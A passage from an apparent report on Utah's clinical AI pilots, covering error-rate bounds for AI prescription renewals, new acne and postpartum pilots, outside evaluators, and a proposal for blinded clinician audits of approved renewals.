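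Even after a passing result, the true disagreement rate could be higher than the observed percentage. With four disagreements in 250 cases, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3.6%, and with nine in the next 1,000, it is about 1.6%.

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced more pilots in October. Besides prescription renewals, they include acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth. The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can propose a first prescription. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case, which is appropriate when there is no earlier prescription to check against.

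The outside evaluators will review the clinical and technical aspects of new proposals before the state approves them. This should help with drug lists, triggers and pass marks, which are all hard to change after launch, but it won't show how a system performs a year later. To assess Doctronic's results, the state is relying on ten volunteer clinicians, whose review was still under way in the autumn. They could help most by taking a random sample of renewals that Doctronic's doctors approved, getting the patients' recent blood tests with their consent, and deciding each case without seeing the AI's recommendation.
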